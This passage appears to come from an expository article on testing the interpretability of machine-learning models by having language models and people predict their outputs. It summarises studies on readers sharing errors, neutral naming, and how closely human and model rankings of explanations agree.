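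Held-out tests measure how often a reader is right on average, and they identified the models whose printouts had the answers written into them. Using several readers can reveal guessing. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83, but the scores for TabPFN and the explainable boosting machine fell to almost zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

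Different readers may still make the same mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, with and without explanations of the classifier. The classifier was wrong about half of the chosen texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score about 50 percent. Readers that saw only the task and the label names scored above 70 percent on several data sets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's errors. Explanations usually added little, and three of the four readers agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions.

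A reader could make the same kind of mistake with the apartment formula by answering from general knowledge that an extra room raises the price, although the weight for rooms is −15. Neutral names such as x₀ and x₁ prevent this, but hiding names can create a different problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced the labels with "Class 1" and "Class 2", the explanation that scored best only revealed which label was which. They recommend including such an explanation in every test as a baseline, and using several readers. Their readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may do better.

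### Is what a language model finds easy also easy for people?

Singh and colleagues did not test their printouts on people, and they say it is unclear how well their scores measure what people can understand. Some researchers have compared people and language models on explanations more generally. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) replaced the participants in a study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models, which reproduced most of the study's conclusions.

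Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated five human studies with 14 models. They compared how people and models ranked the explanations rather than their raw scores, because rankings can agree even when scores are badly calibrated. The rankings generally agreed, but less so when the differences between people's results were small. In one study, healthcare professionals had used different explanations to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but only five did so clearly.

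People and language models also seem to find some of the same tasks hard. Counterfactual questions were among the hardest for GPT-4o, and in the experiments described earlier, people did worse at judging or choosing a change than at making a single prediction. But people can struggle with linear regression, which was one of the easiest standard models for GPT-4o. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants saw explanations of a linear classifier's predictions and could edit texts to see how its output changed, but they still predicted that output only slightly better than chance. That classifier gave a weight to every word, so it was much larger than the equations in the reading test.

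How a model is displayed may matter as much as the model itself. GPT-4o passed only 49 percent of the tests on the explainable boosting machine, which it had to read as text instead of curves. It passed 73 percent on SmartAdditive, one of the new models, which prints each bent curve as a list of intervals with a number for each. A person would probably find the curve easier to follow than the list, so the model that GPT-4o reads better could be the worse choice for a human reader.
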